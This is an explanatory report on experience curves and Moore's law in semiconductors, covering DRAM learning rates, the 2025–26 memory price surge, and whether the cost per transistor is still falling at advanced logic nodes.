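# Experience curves in semiconductors and the falling cost of computing hardware

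## What an experience curve claims, and how it relates to Moore's law

An experience curve is a rule that the cost of a unit falls by about the same percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. That percentage is the product's learning rate. With a learning rate of 20%, a product that cost $100 when the world had made a million of them costs $80 at two million and $64 at four million. The rule is also called Wright's law, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) traces it to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of airplane manufacture. Under this rule, cost depends on cumulative production and not on the date.

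Chips have become cheaper so steadily that a time-trend model, which ignores production and assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, fits almost as well as an experience curve. Many papers call this model Moore's law, although Gordon Moore's own observation was about the number of transistors (the tiny switches that make up digital circuits) on a chip. The two models give the same cost forecasts as long as production keeps growing at its usual pace, but different ones when growth speeds up or slows down.

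### What makes a chip cheap or dear

Manufacturers build chips on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cut the wafer into rectangles. Each rectangle is a chip, or die. Density is the number of transistors per unit of silicon area. Yield is the share of the chips on a wafer that work. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as 28 nm or 2 nm, and each new node allows smaller features and so a higher density. These terms combine into an identity:

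cost per transistor = wafer cost ÷ (usable wafer area × density × yield)

Usable area excludes the wafer's rim, where whole rectangular chips do not fit. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2021) writes the same identity as the product of two terms, the processing cost per unit area of working silicon and the area per transistor. Flamm leaves out packaging and testing because fabrication accounts for most of a chip's cost.

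In a hypothetical example, a $10,000 wafer with 70,000 mm² of usable area, 100 million transistors per mm² and a yield of 80% gives 5.6 trillion working transistors, or 560 million per dollar. At a yield of 40%, the same wafer gives 280 million per dollar.

Better yield is the route closest to what people usually mean by learning. Course notes at UMBC, a university in Maryland, state it as a rule of thumb that yield improves with experience in making a component, and that twice the yield means half the cost. Yield depends on how many defects the wafer has and on how large the chip is, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. A textbook supplement on chip costs, *In More Depth*, gives an empirical formula:

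yield = 1 ÷ (1 + defects per unit area × chip area ÷ 2)²

With one defect per square centimetre, a chip of 1 cm² has a yield of 44%. Halving the defect density raises the yield to 64% and makes each working chip about 31% cheaper. Manufacturers can also use such gains to make larger chips. The supplement lists memory chips from 1980 to 1992 whose yield stayed between 43% and 48% while their area grew from 0.16 to 0.97 cm². By the formula, defects per unit area must have fallen roughly sixfold, an improvement that the yield figures alone don't show.

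Increases in density, by contrast, lowered costs partly on a schedule, because the industry coordinated new nodes through a shared roadmap with target dates. According to Flamm, each new node cut the smallest dimension of a circuit by 30%, which halves the area of a circuit element. If working silicon costs the same per unit area as before, a transistor then costs half as much. Until the mid-1990s a new node usually arrived every three years, which implies that the cost of a transistor fell 21% a year. When the interval shortened to two years, the implied fall rose to almost 30% a year.

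The third term is the wafer. Processing became more expensive with each node, but the industry occasionally moved to larger wafers, which sharply cut the processing cost per unit area. The move to 300 mm wafers came around 2002. Flamm cites an estimate that processing cost per square centimetre rose 5.5% a year between 1983 and 1998. Yields also rose, so the cost per square centimetre of working silicon stayed roughly flat.

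### Price as a stand-in for cost

Most experience curves plot prices because outsiders seldom see a chipmaker's costs. Lafond and colleagues would have preferred to use unit costs in their tests but often had only prices. They warn that using prices biases the result whenever costs and prices change at different rates.

A constant percentage margin doesn't distort a learning rate estimated from prices, since price and cost then fall together, but a changing margin can distort it considerably. Suppose cost falls from $100 to $80 over one doubling of production, a true learning rate of 20%. If the maker's margin shrinks from 20% of the price to 10%, the price drops from $125 to $89, and the apparent learning rate is 29%. If the margin instead widens to 30%, as it might in a shortage, the price drops only to $114, and the apparent rate is under 9%. Companies that expect to learn may also sell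 their first units at or below cost to win the market, which makes the price curve flatter than the cost curve. These swings may average out over decades, but that is a much weaker assumption over a few years. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, explicitly makes his price forecast conditional on prices roughly tracking unit costs in the long run.

### Wright's formula

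Wright's law is a straight line on logarithmic axes:

log cost = a + w × log cumulative production

Here a sets the starting level, and the slope w, called the experience exponent, is negative when costs fall. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^w, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^w. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses the same conversion for power-plant parts. An exponent of −0.32 corresponds to a learning rate of about 20%, −0.70 to about 38%, and −1 to 50%.

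A learning rate is measured per doubling of cumulative output, so it depends on whether output is counted in chips or bits. If a factory makes the same number of memory chips every year and each year's chips hold more bits than the last, cumulative bits double faster than cumulative chips.

Production before the records begin is also a problem. Lafond and colleagues estimate it by assuming that output had always grown at the rate seen in the data, so that earlier production equals the first recorded year's output divided by the growth rate. This adds two years' worth of output for a product growing 50% a year, and a hundred years' worth for one growing 1% a year.

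### What Moore observed

Putting more components on an integrated circuit spreads the cost of its package over more of them, but beyond some size, defects cancel the saving. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit and noted that this number had been doubling every year. He projected that it would reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975, and expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth within five years.

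Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of 32. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to clever circuit and device design, which wasted less of the surface. He thought better design could add little more and expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade. Moore's law now usually refers to this two-year version.

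Both doubling times describe the number of components on a chip, not their cost. As Flamm points out in his 2004 paper, a chip with four times the components could be the size of a pizza, and each component might well cost more than before. Moore's tenfold cost reduction followed from his assumption that packaging made up most of a chip's cost and would stay constant per chip. By 1975 fabrication made up most of the cost, so deriving cost from transistor counts required the wafer, density and yield terms of the identity above.

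### Why the two models are so hard to tell apart

Sahal pointed out in 1979 that steady growth in production turns Wright's law into a time trend. Let cumulative production grow at a constant logarithmic rate r, and let t be the year:

log cumulative production = k + r × t

Substituting this into Wright's formula gives

log cost = (a + w × k) + (w × r) × t

So the logarithm of cost changes by w × r every year, as the time-trend model assumes. Conversely, if cost falls at a steady rate for reasons unrelated to production, and production also grows steadily, a plot of cost against production is a perfect experience curve. Its exponent is the cost trend divided by the production trend.

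If w = −0.70 and r = 0.60, close to the values Lafond and colleagues estimate for computer memory, cumulative production grows 82% a year and log cost changes by −0.42, which means cost falls by about 34%. A time trend fitted to the same history also gives 34%. If r then halves to 0.30, the annual fall shrinks to about 19% under Wright's law but stays at 34% under the time trend. After five years at the lower growth rate, a product that started at $100 costs $35 under Wright's law and $12 under the time trend.

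The identity also explains some strange learning rates. Lafond and colleagues' data include milk, for which they use a measure of performance in place of cost. That measure improved by only 2% a year, yet its exponent of −2.59 implies a learning rate of 83%, more than twice that of computer memory. Cumulative milk production grew so slowly that a doubling would take about a century, so the learning rate reflects a century of small improvements and is poor evidence that dairy farmers learn faster than chipmakers.

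### Tests on past data

Theory cannot separate the models under steady growth, so researchers have compared their forecasts. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected annual prices or costs and production for 62 technologies, from chemicals and beer to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They fitted each formula to the data before a past date, forecast the later years and measured the errors on a logarithmic scale. Wright's law forecast best among the formulas they tested, with the time trend close behind. The errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

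Nagy and colleagues also tested a formula based on each year's production alone. It did worse at short horizons, which suggests that cumulative production carries some information of its own. A formula that included both cumulative production and time fitted the past well but made such erratic forecasts that they dropped it. Cumulative production and time move together so closely that a regression cannot reliably separate their effects.

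Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise on 51 products with a different statistical method. They related each year's change in cost to that year's change in cumulative production, estimated the relation from windows of only five yearly changes, and forecast as many later years as the data allowed. Even though the Wright's law forecasts used the true future production, they were only slightly better than the time trend's. The two models' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Wright's law seemed a little more accurate at the longest horizons, but few forecasts reach that far.

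A real forecaster also has to guess future production, so the small advantage may disappear in practice. The two tests are also not fully independent, because both draw mainly on a database built at the Santa Fe Institute and J. Doyne Farmer is an author of both. Lafond and colleagues took their series largely from published experience curves, many of them for chemicals, so the products are not a random sample. They mention a 2008 study by Alberth that found the experience curve vastly superior to a time trend, and later work by Magee and others in which costs kept falling exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

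The near-tie arises because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out the ups and downs of yearly output. If yearly output has been growing at a logarithmic rate of 0.60 and then levels off, cumulative production still rises 45% the following year, compared with 82% before. Lafond and colleagues show that the variance of growth in cumulative production is approximately the variance of growth in yearly production times tanh(g/2), where g is the average growth rate. At g = 0.60 this cuts the typical fluctuation nearly in half, and at g = 0.10 by almost four-fifths. The logarithm of cumulative production therefore looks much like a straight line in time. This makes w hard to estimate precisely, because a precise estimate needs cumulative production to grow unevenly, which it rarely does.

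A clear test of Wright's law against a time trend needs products whose growth has changed pace. Nagy and colleagues had too few, but solar power may provide such a test. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) note that solar and wind cannot keep expanding at current rates much beyond the mid-2030s without supplying all useful energy. A time trend puts the median cost of solar electricity in 2050 at about $8 per megawatt-hour, while Wright's law with plausible slower growth gives $12 to $15. They consider it an open question which method is better.

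### Nordhaus's objection

Forecast accuracy leaves open whether production causes the fall in cost. The economist William Nordhaus argued that part of the causation runs the other way, because cheaper products sell in larger numbers. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warns that this creates serious problems for models that rely on learning curves. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate the argument with two equations, assuming that price equals cost:

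change in log cost = −outside progress + w × change in log cumulative production

change in log output = −elasticity × change in log cost + outside growth in demand

Outside progress is any improvement that does not depend on making the product, such as advances in other industries. The elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose a product has no learning, so w is zero. Its cost falls by 0.30 log points a year for outside reasons, its elasticity is 1.8, and demand grows by a further 0.05 a year. Output then grows by 1.8 × 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.59 a year, and in the long run cumulative production grows at the same rate. An analyst who plots cost against cumulative production finds a slope of −0.30 ÷ 0.59, or about −0.51, and reports a learning rate of 30%.

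A mixture of outside progress and true learning can produce the same slope. The table compares the first case with a second that has slower outside progress and a modest learning effect, but the same elasticity and outside demand growth.

| | No learning | Some learning |
|---|---|---|
| Outside progress, log points a year | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| True learning rate | 0% | 13% |
| Fall in cost, log points a year | 0.30 | 0.33 |
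| Growth of output, log points a year | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Learning rate read off the curve | 30% | 30% |

The curve can still forecast cost if outside progress and buyers' response to price stay as they were, because cost and cumulative production will then keep moving together, whatever the cause. But a government or company can't rely on it to work out what extra production would achieve. An additional doubling brought about by subsidy would not lower cost at all in the first case and would lower it by 13% in the second, whereas the curve implies a 30% reduction in both.

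Separating the causes requires production that changed for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found such a case in American military production during the Second World War. Battlefield needs set demand, and output rose steeply and then fell, so cumulative production no longer rose in step with time. They assembled 152 monthly series on labour productivity for aircraft, ships and vehicles, early and late unit costs for 523 products, and ten indices of contract prices. Experience and a time trend independent of experience each accounted for roughly half of the fall in cost, though the balance varied widely between products. They reported the same split in the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022).

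Armoured cars and bombers are poor proxies for chips, so the wartime split is not a sound estimate for them, but it does illustrate how much the split matters in the earlier example. If half of the 34% annual fall, measured in log points, came from experience and half from outside progress, halving the growth of cumulative production would slow the fall to about 27% a year. That is roughly midway between the 19% predicted by Wright's law and the unchanged 34% predicted by the time trend.

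## Memory chips: learning within a generation, the long price fall and the 2026 shortage

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the standard working memory of computers, is well suited to testing Wright's law. Chips of the same type are nearly identical whoever makes them and sell at a common market price, and DRAM comes in distinct generations. A 4K chip stores about 4,000 bits, a 16K chip about 16,000, and a 16M chip about 16 million. According to Flamm, a new generation with four times the bits arrived about every three years from the mid-1970s. An analyst can count either the chips of one generation or the bits across all generations, and the two counts give very different learning rates.

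### Learning on one generation of chips

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied each generation of memory chips separately. They had quarterly data for 1974 to 1992 on the average price of each generation from 4K to 16M, and on how many chips each of 32 firms shipped. They report eight learning rates, one for each of the seven generations and one for a 5-volt version of the 16K chip, which they treated as a separate product.

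A simple regression of price on the world's cumulative shipments gave learning rates between 16% and 24%. But margins probably shrank as each generation aged, because one firm usually introduced a new chip and later faced as many as 20 competitors. Irwin and Klenow had no cost data for individual firms, so they inferred each firm's marginal cost (the cost of making one more chip) from its market share. They used a standard model in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce:

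marginal cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ elasticity)

They set the elasticity of demand at 1.8. At that value, a monopolist's marginal cost is 44% of its price, while the marginal cost of a firm with an 18% share is 90% of its price. If the monopolist's share fell to 18% and its marginal cost stayed the same, its price would fall by about half without any learning.

The marginal cost in this formula is net of the value of experience, because making a chip today lowers the cost of later chips.

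Irwin and Klenow then estimated how marginal cost fell with experience. They defined a firm's experience as its own cumulative output plus a fraction of other firms' cumulative output. The learning rate averaged 20%, and ranged from 10% for the 16M chip, which had just entered production, to 27% for the 16K chip. Elasticities of 1.4 and 2.2 gave almost the same average.

In a more precise version of the estimate, a firm learned about 0.3 times as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own, whether or not the two firms were in the same country. But the rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so firms usually learned more from their rivals' total output than from their own. For example, a firm that had made 1 million chips while its rivals made 9 million would have the equivalent of 3.7 million chips' experience, 2.7 million of it from rivals.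 This lends some support to the usual practice of plotting costs against the whole industry's output.

Most of this learning took the form of better yield. Irwin and Klenow write that as many as 90% of chips may fail early in a generation, but fewer than 10% once production matures. If processing a wafer costs the same throughout, raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of a working chip to a ninth. At a learning rate of 20%, this takes about ten doublings of cumulative output, or roughly a 900-fold increase. Learning on one type of chip then runs out, because even a perfect yield would lower the cost by only another 10%.

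Little of what a firm learns from making one generation of memory chip carries over to the next. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with the previous generation mattered in only two of seven cases. As experience for making 16K chips, each 4K chip a firm had made was worth about 0.36 of a 16K chip. Each 256K chip was worth about 0.13 of a 1M chip. Seven firms entered the market with the 64K chip without having made the 16K chip. These findings are hard to reconcile with a single learning process that continued from one generation to the next and steadily lowered the price of a bit.

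### How firm is the 20% figure?

Before Irwin and Klenow, economists usually quoted a learning rate of 28% for semiconductors. Irwin and Klenow traced this number through a 1988 simulation of trade policy and a 1983 government report to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 US Department of Commerce study. The department had compared average prices with the output of all integrated circuits from 1964 to 1975, using data from a Morgan Stanley newsletter. It had no cost data, lumped every kind of chip together, and probably left out foreign production.

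Other early estimates were based on equally little data. In 1991, Andrew Dick reported a learning rate of 19% for 1K DRAM, from seven annual observations, and 7% for 4K DRAM, from six. Irwin and Klenow's estimates for 4K DRAM were between 20% and 22%.

Their own average hides some instability. When they allowed costs to follow a time trend as well, the average learning rate only slipped to 18%, but the rates for the newest chips changed a great deal:

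| Generation | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | 23% | 22% |
| 256K | 20% | 21% |
| 1M | 18% | 1% |
| 4M | 19% | 32% |
| 16M | 16% | 7% |

Experience is hard to separate from time within a single generation too. In a 1992 study, Harald Gruber found no significant learning for DRAM once he included both current output and time. Siebert, in *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found smaller learning effects after accounting for firms making several generations at once. Siebert also found that firms learn more at the start of a chip's life, as expected if most learning comes from improving yield. A learning rate of about 20% per doubling of cumulative chip output is a reasonable estimate for the older generations, but the true rate may well be lower.

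### Why the curve for bits is steeper

The curve for bits is nearly twice as steep. Lafond and colleagues used a DRAM series with 37 annual observations, in which the price fell about 36% a year while cumulative production grew about 89% a year. Their exponent of −0.680 implies a learning rate of 38%.

Most of the gap can come from the choice of unit. For example, if bits per chip rise 16-fold and the cumulative number of chips rises 8-fold, cumulative bits rise 128-fold. Cumulative bits have then doubled seven times and cumulative chips only three times.

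| | No learning per chip | 20% learning per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a chip at the start | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Cost of a chip at the end | $10.00 | $5.12 |
| Cost per bit at the end, as a share of the start | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative bits | 33% | 39% |

Even if manufacturers learned nothing about making a chip more cheaply, the learning rate for bits would be 33%, because each chip holds more bits for the same money. Including Irwin and Klenow's 20% learning rate raises it to 39%, close to the figure from Lafond and colleagues. In log terms, putting more bits on a chip accounts for about four-fifths of the fall at the 39% rate.

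The example simplifies the history by treating chips of all generations as one product and assuming that a chip with more bits costs no more to process. Even so, if a manufacturer doubled cumulative output by making more of the same chip, cumulative bits would double too, but the best guess for the fall in cost would be 20% rather than 38%, because the larger figure depends on denser chips continuing to arrive at their historical pace.

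### Slower progress since the 2000s

Denser chips no longer arrive at that pace. A DRAM cell stores one bit with one transistor and one capacitor, so transistor counts follow the number of bits. IC Insights' *Transistor Count Trends Continue to Track with Moore's Law* (2020) puts the growth in transistors per DRAM chip at about 45% a year until the early 2000s, and about 20% a year from then until the 16-gigabit chip of 2016. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Memory Mania*, report that density has only doubled over the past decade, whereas at its fastest it rose about 100-fold in ten years. They attribute the slowdown to the physics of the cell. The capacitor is now a column up to a hundred times as tall as it is wide, and it holds so few electrons that the signal is hard to distinguish from noise.

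The fall in prices has slowed as well. Bergal (2020) compared two series for the price of a gigabyte of DRAM. The price fell about 36% a year in the series from 1957 to 2018 and about 33% a year in the one from 1991 to 2019. From 2010 onwards, it fell only 15% and 12% a year respectively. The two series may share some data, so their agreement is not strong confirmation.

A forecast that extended the old time trend from 2010 would have been badly wrong. Whether Wright's law would have done better depends on how fast output grew. At an exponent of −0.68, prices fall 15% a year if the cumulative number of bits produced grows about 27% a year. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, projected in January that DRAM production would grow 24% in 2026. Growth of that order is therefore plausible, but one year's forecast is poor evidence about the 2010s.

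The exponent may also have changed. If chips have the same 20% learning rate as in the example above, but bits per chip only double while cumulative chips rise 64-fold, cumulative bits still double seven times, but the cost per bit falls by only 25% per doubling instead of 39%. A Wright's law forecast in bits can therefore fail when density grows more slowly, even if the learning rate per chip stays the same. Slower density growth may also have held back output, because bits became cheaper more slowly and buyers had less reason to buy more.

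Prices alone can't show how much of a slowdown comes from technology. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006) examined an earlier change of pace in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*. Quality-adjusted DRAM prices fell about 28% a year from 1975 to 1994, about 48% a year from 1994 to 2001, and more slowly after that. Using the accounts of Micron, the largest American producer, they divided the price per transistor into cost and margin. Costs fell faster in the late 1990s and more slowly from 2001, but changes in the margin also contributed a good deal to both shifts in prices. The slower fall in costs after 2001 did not coincide with a slowdown in new technology, because new nodes kept arriving on the faster schedule until at least 2004. Seven years of prices were therefore not enough to determine the pace of technical progress. The slowdown since 2010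 has lasted longer, and the density figures make it more likely that a slower fall in costs accounts for a large part of it.

### The shortage of 2025–26

Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* traces the latest price rise to early 2025, when manufacturers discontinued older types of memory. The shortage then spread to all general-purpose DRAM as data centres ordered more memory for AI. The research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*.

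Worldwide DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures reported in Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026). TrendForce's figures are similar, rising from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Evertiq, *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25*, 2025) to more than $192 billion a year later (Evertiq, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026).

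Counterpoint also reported that shipments, measured in bits, rose only about 4%. *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, shows that this is growth since the previous quarter, so it can't be combined with the annual rise in revenue to calculate how much prices rose over the year. If shipments grew over the year by the 24% that Counterpoint Research projected for production, the average price per bit was about 3.8 times as high as a year earlier. This is a rough estimate, because it uses a forecast for the whole year in place of actual shipments.

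Some prices rose further. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* gives the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, a common type in new computers, as $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, 5.5 times as much. The average price of all DRAM was $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter. At the peak of the previous boom, in 2018, server memory cost about $1 per gigabit.

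DRAM prices have always been erratic, but this 3.8-fold rise is far outside the usual range. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, the logarithm of the price changed by −0.446 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.383. If the changes followed a normal distribution, prices would rise in about one year out of eight. This rise is a change of +1.33, more than four and a half standard deviations above the average. Knowing how much the industry produced would hardly have helped to predict it, because the yearly scatter around their experience curve is 0.380, almost the same as around the time trend. The increase cancelled about three years of falling prices at the historical pace of 36% a year, or about eight years at the 15% pace seen since 2010.

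### Prices up, costs down

TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (2026) reports that manufacturers' cost per bit kept falling while selling prices rose for every kind of DRAM. The firm, which analyses the chip industry, projects that manufacturers will earn operating income of $1.6 trillion on revenue of $2 trillion from 2026 to 2028, a margin of 80%.

Such a price rise can go entirely to the manufacturer's margin, even as costs fall. Suppose that before the shortage a manufacturer sold some quantity of memory for $100 that cost $70 to make. Over the next year it moves further down its cost curve and the cost falls 15%, to about $60, while the price rises to $380. Its margin rises from 30% to 84%.

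Prices can move so far from costs because supply responds slowly. Patel and colleagues explain that new factories take years to build and more time to reach good yields, so when demand jumps, buyers bid against each other for a nearly fixed quantity. Meanwhile, manufacturing processes keep improving. Samsung's newest DRAM process makes about 70% more bits per wafer than the process two steps older, if yields are equal. That would cut the cost per bit by about 41% if wafers cost the same to process, but newer processes tend to cost more.

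A shortage caused by government policy in the 1980s had a similar but smaller effect. Under a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, the Japanese government pressed its chipmakers to produce less. Irwin and Klenow estimate that for 64K and 256K chips, this had about the same impact as a 25% increase in the Japanese firms' costs, though the firms had lost none of their production experience.

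An experience curve drawn from prices would now be very misleading. If prices fall 15% a year for nine years and then rise 3.8-fold in the tenth, they end up only about 12% below where they started. A curve fitted to the two end points would show almost no learning, even if costs had fallen 15% a year in all ten years.

However, buyers pay the market price rather than the production cost, and on the rough estimate above, a fixed budget bought about a quarter as much memory in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. This matters for AI hardware, which needs a lot of DRAM. TrendForce expects contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise another 10–15% in the fourth quarter (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). The increase is smaller than before partly because long-term agreements cap the price of about half of all purchases.

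Earlier booms ended when manufacturers built too much. Patel and colleagues describe how the shortage of 1993–94 turned into a glut by 1995–96, when prices fell by more than 60%. Prices would now have to fall by almost 80% to return to the trend of the 2010s. That may not happen soon, since Counterpoint expects most of the new factories to start production only in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Until then, forecasts of memory prices depend more on manufacturers' margins than on their learning rate.

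## Transistors and logic chips: has the cost per transistor stopped falling?

Logic chips, such as the processors in phones and computers, carry out calculations instead of storing data. Their transistors became cheaper for decades because each new node increased transistor density by a larger percentage than it increased the cost of a wafer. Engineers and economists disagree about whether the cost per transistor is still falling, partly because some measure manufacturers' costs, some measure the price customers pay for wafers, and others measure the price of finished processors.

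### The long record

The longest series of transistor prices covers every kind of chip. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) estimated how many transistors the whole industry shipped each year from 1968 to 2004, and divided the industry's revenue by that number to get an average price. By 2004 the industry was shipping more than a billion billion transistors a year, and a dollar bought about ten million of them.

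Lafond and colleagues fitted an experience curve to 38 yearly observations of transistor prices, from a database that draws partly on Moore's chapter. The price fell about 39% a year while the cumulative number of transistors grew about 79% a year. The exponent of −0.849 implies a learning rate of about 44%, higher than for bits of DRAM. Again, the experience curve fits only slightly better than the time trend, with a yearly scatter of 0.226 compared with 0.240.

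Most of these transistors are in memory chips, so the series is a poor guide to logic. Moore notes that a DRAM transistor cost less than the average and a microprocessor transistor somewhat more. A change in the mix alone can therefore lower the average. For example, if a logic transistor costs ten times as much as a memory transistor and both prices stay fixed, the average price falls by 65% when memory's share of all transistors rises from 50% to 90%.

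Moore also observed that the price of silicon area had stayed at around a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business. In the mid-2000s it was about $2 billion an acre for microprocessors and $0.8 billion for memory, or roughly 49 and 20 cents per square millimetre. If the price of area is constant, doubling density every two years lowers the cost per transistor by only 29% a year. The rest of the 39% fall probably has other causes, such as the growing share of memory.

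### Did the decline stop at 28 nm?

TSMC, the largest foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others), was mass-producing 28 nm chips by 2012. Or-Bach (2014) argued that 28 nm was the last node to make transistors cheaper. Or-Bach expected newer nodes to cut the cost per transistor very little. The on-chip memory and input/output circuits in most chips would also shrink poorly, so most designs would cost more on a newer node than at 28 nm.

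Or-Bach has a commercial interest in this conclusion because he runs MonolithIC 3D, a company that promotes stacking circuits as an alternative to shrinking them. But he reports that Milind Shah of Google, a large chip buyer, later agreed. At the 2023 IEDM, an annual conference on electronic devices, Shah said that each new node had once cut the cost of a transistor by about 30%, but that this pattern had stalled at 28 nm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Shah's chart shows that the cost of 100 million gates (small circuits of a few transistors each) stays flat or rises at nodes after 28 nm.

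Foundry customers behaved as if the cost per transistor had stopped falling. Flamm records public complaints from Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom that their manufacturing costs had stopped falling or were falling more slowly. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm node and kept their graphics chips at 28 nm for five years, until 2016. Samsung's director of foundry marketing said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm and would keep rising.

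The best evidence that the cost per transistor was still falling came from Intel, which then made nearly all its processors in its own plants. In 2015 Intel told investors that a transistor at its 14 nm node cost 38% less than one at 22 nm. Processing a square millimetre of silicon had become 29% more expensive, but the area per transistor had fallen by more than half.

However, Intel's figures are hard to rely on. In 2012 the company showed the cost per transistor falling by 89% between its 90 nm and 22 nm nodes, but in 2015 it put the same fall at 74%. Flamm thinks one important reason is that Intel changed how it measured density. It had previously divided the number of transistors on a real chip by the chip's area. The newer measure was theoretical, and apparently left out the extra space a real chip needs for wiring.

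Delays to new nodes also slow the annual fall in cost per transistor. Intel expected its 10 nm node to cut that cost by another 41%. If the node had arrived in 2017, as planned, that would have been a fall of 21% a year. It arrived in 2019, and the same reduction spread over five years is less than 10% a year.

Intel and the foundries' customers could both have been right, because they counted different costs. Intel's figures probably covered only processing. A foundry's customer also has to pay for the chip's design and its photomasks, the patterned plates used to project the circuit onto the wafer. Flamm cites estimates of $10–18 million for a set of masks at 14 nm, up from less than $1 million at 130 nm, and of $270 million for designing an advanced chip. Processing a wafer cost roughly $6,000–10,000. Spread over 5,000 wafers, the masks add $2,000–3,600 to the cost of each wafer and the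 design adds $54,000. Over 500,000 wafers, the masks add less than $40 each and the design adds $540.

So a company with huge volumes could still save money by moving to a new node when a smaller company could not. It is fair to say that many foundry customers have faced flat costs since 28 nm, but that doesn't show that transistors stopped getting cheaper for every manufacturer in 2012. If Shah's chart is in current dollars, the real cost also fell slightly. With inflation of 2.5% a year, a cost that stays flat for 11 years falls by 24% in real terms.

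### Wafer prices at 2 nm

The case for rising costs is stronger at the newest nodes. According to the phone news site PhoneArena, EE Times reported in August 2025 that TSMC would charge $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer, 50% more than the $20,000 it charged for a 3 nm wafer. A later report from Taiwan put the increase at only 10–20%. According to PhoneArena, that would mean either that a 2 nm wafer costs $22,000–24,000, or that it costs $30,000 and a 3 nm wafer already costs $25,000–27,000.

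If a 2 nm wafer holds 15% more transistors than a 3 nm wafer and the same share of chips work, these prices imply:

| Price of a 3 nm wafer | Price of a 2 nm wafer | Change in price per wafer | Change in price per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $30,000 | +50% | +30% |
| $26,000 | $30,000 | +15% | 0% |
| $20,000 | $24,000 | +20% | +4% |
| $20,000 | $22,000 | +10% | −4% |

Only the first version gives a large increase, but none comes close to the old 30% reduction per node. The result also depends on yield. If 70% of chips from the new node work at launch, compared with 85% from the mature node, the price per working transistor rises by 21% even in the second row.

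A 15% gain in density doesn't apply equally to every part of a chip. Lammers reports in Semiconductor Digest that TSMC's 2 nm process fits 38.1 megabits of on-chip memory into a square millimetre, compared with 32 at 5 nm, a gain of 19% over two generations. If a wafer's price rises by more than 19% between the two nodes, each bit of on-chip memory costs more.

These are prices, and TSMC's costs are much lower. PhoneArena gives the company's target gross margin as 53%. At that margin, a $30,000 wafer would cost about $14,000 to make. TSMC could therefore raise the price per transistor while its cost per transistor was still falling.

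Cost estimates nevertheless show the same trend. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, models the cost of manufacturing a large AI chip at TSMC before packaging, and estimates that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 at 5 nm and about $11 at A16, the node after 2 nm. Bajarin treats the $11 figure as the middle of a wide range and is more confident about the direction of the change than about the figure itself. By these estimates, the cost per transistor was already nearly flat before 2 nm and is now rising.

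Part of the increase comes from the cost of the factory. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28–30 billion at 2 nm and A16. Spread over five years of full production, this is about $5,300 a wafer at 5 nm and $9,300–10,000 at the newer nodes. These figures depend on the period chosen, and a wafer looks much cheaper once the owner has written off the equipment. TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) models costs by the age of each plant, as well as its size and location.

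Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, also concludes that the cost of a given area of wafer now rises faster than density. This carries some weight because Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights, had defended Moore's law for more than 40 years. When density gains are very small, general inflation is enough to make the cost per transistor rise instead of fall. TechInsights' *Moore's Law broken?* gives the example of a node that adds 7% to density after two years of 4% inflation. If wafer prices rise only with inflation, they go up by 8.2%, and the cost per transistor rises by about 1%.

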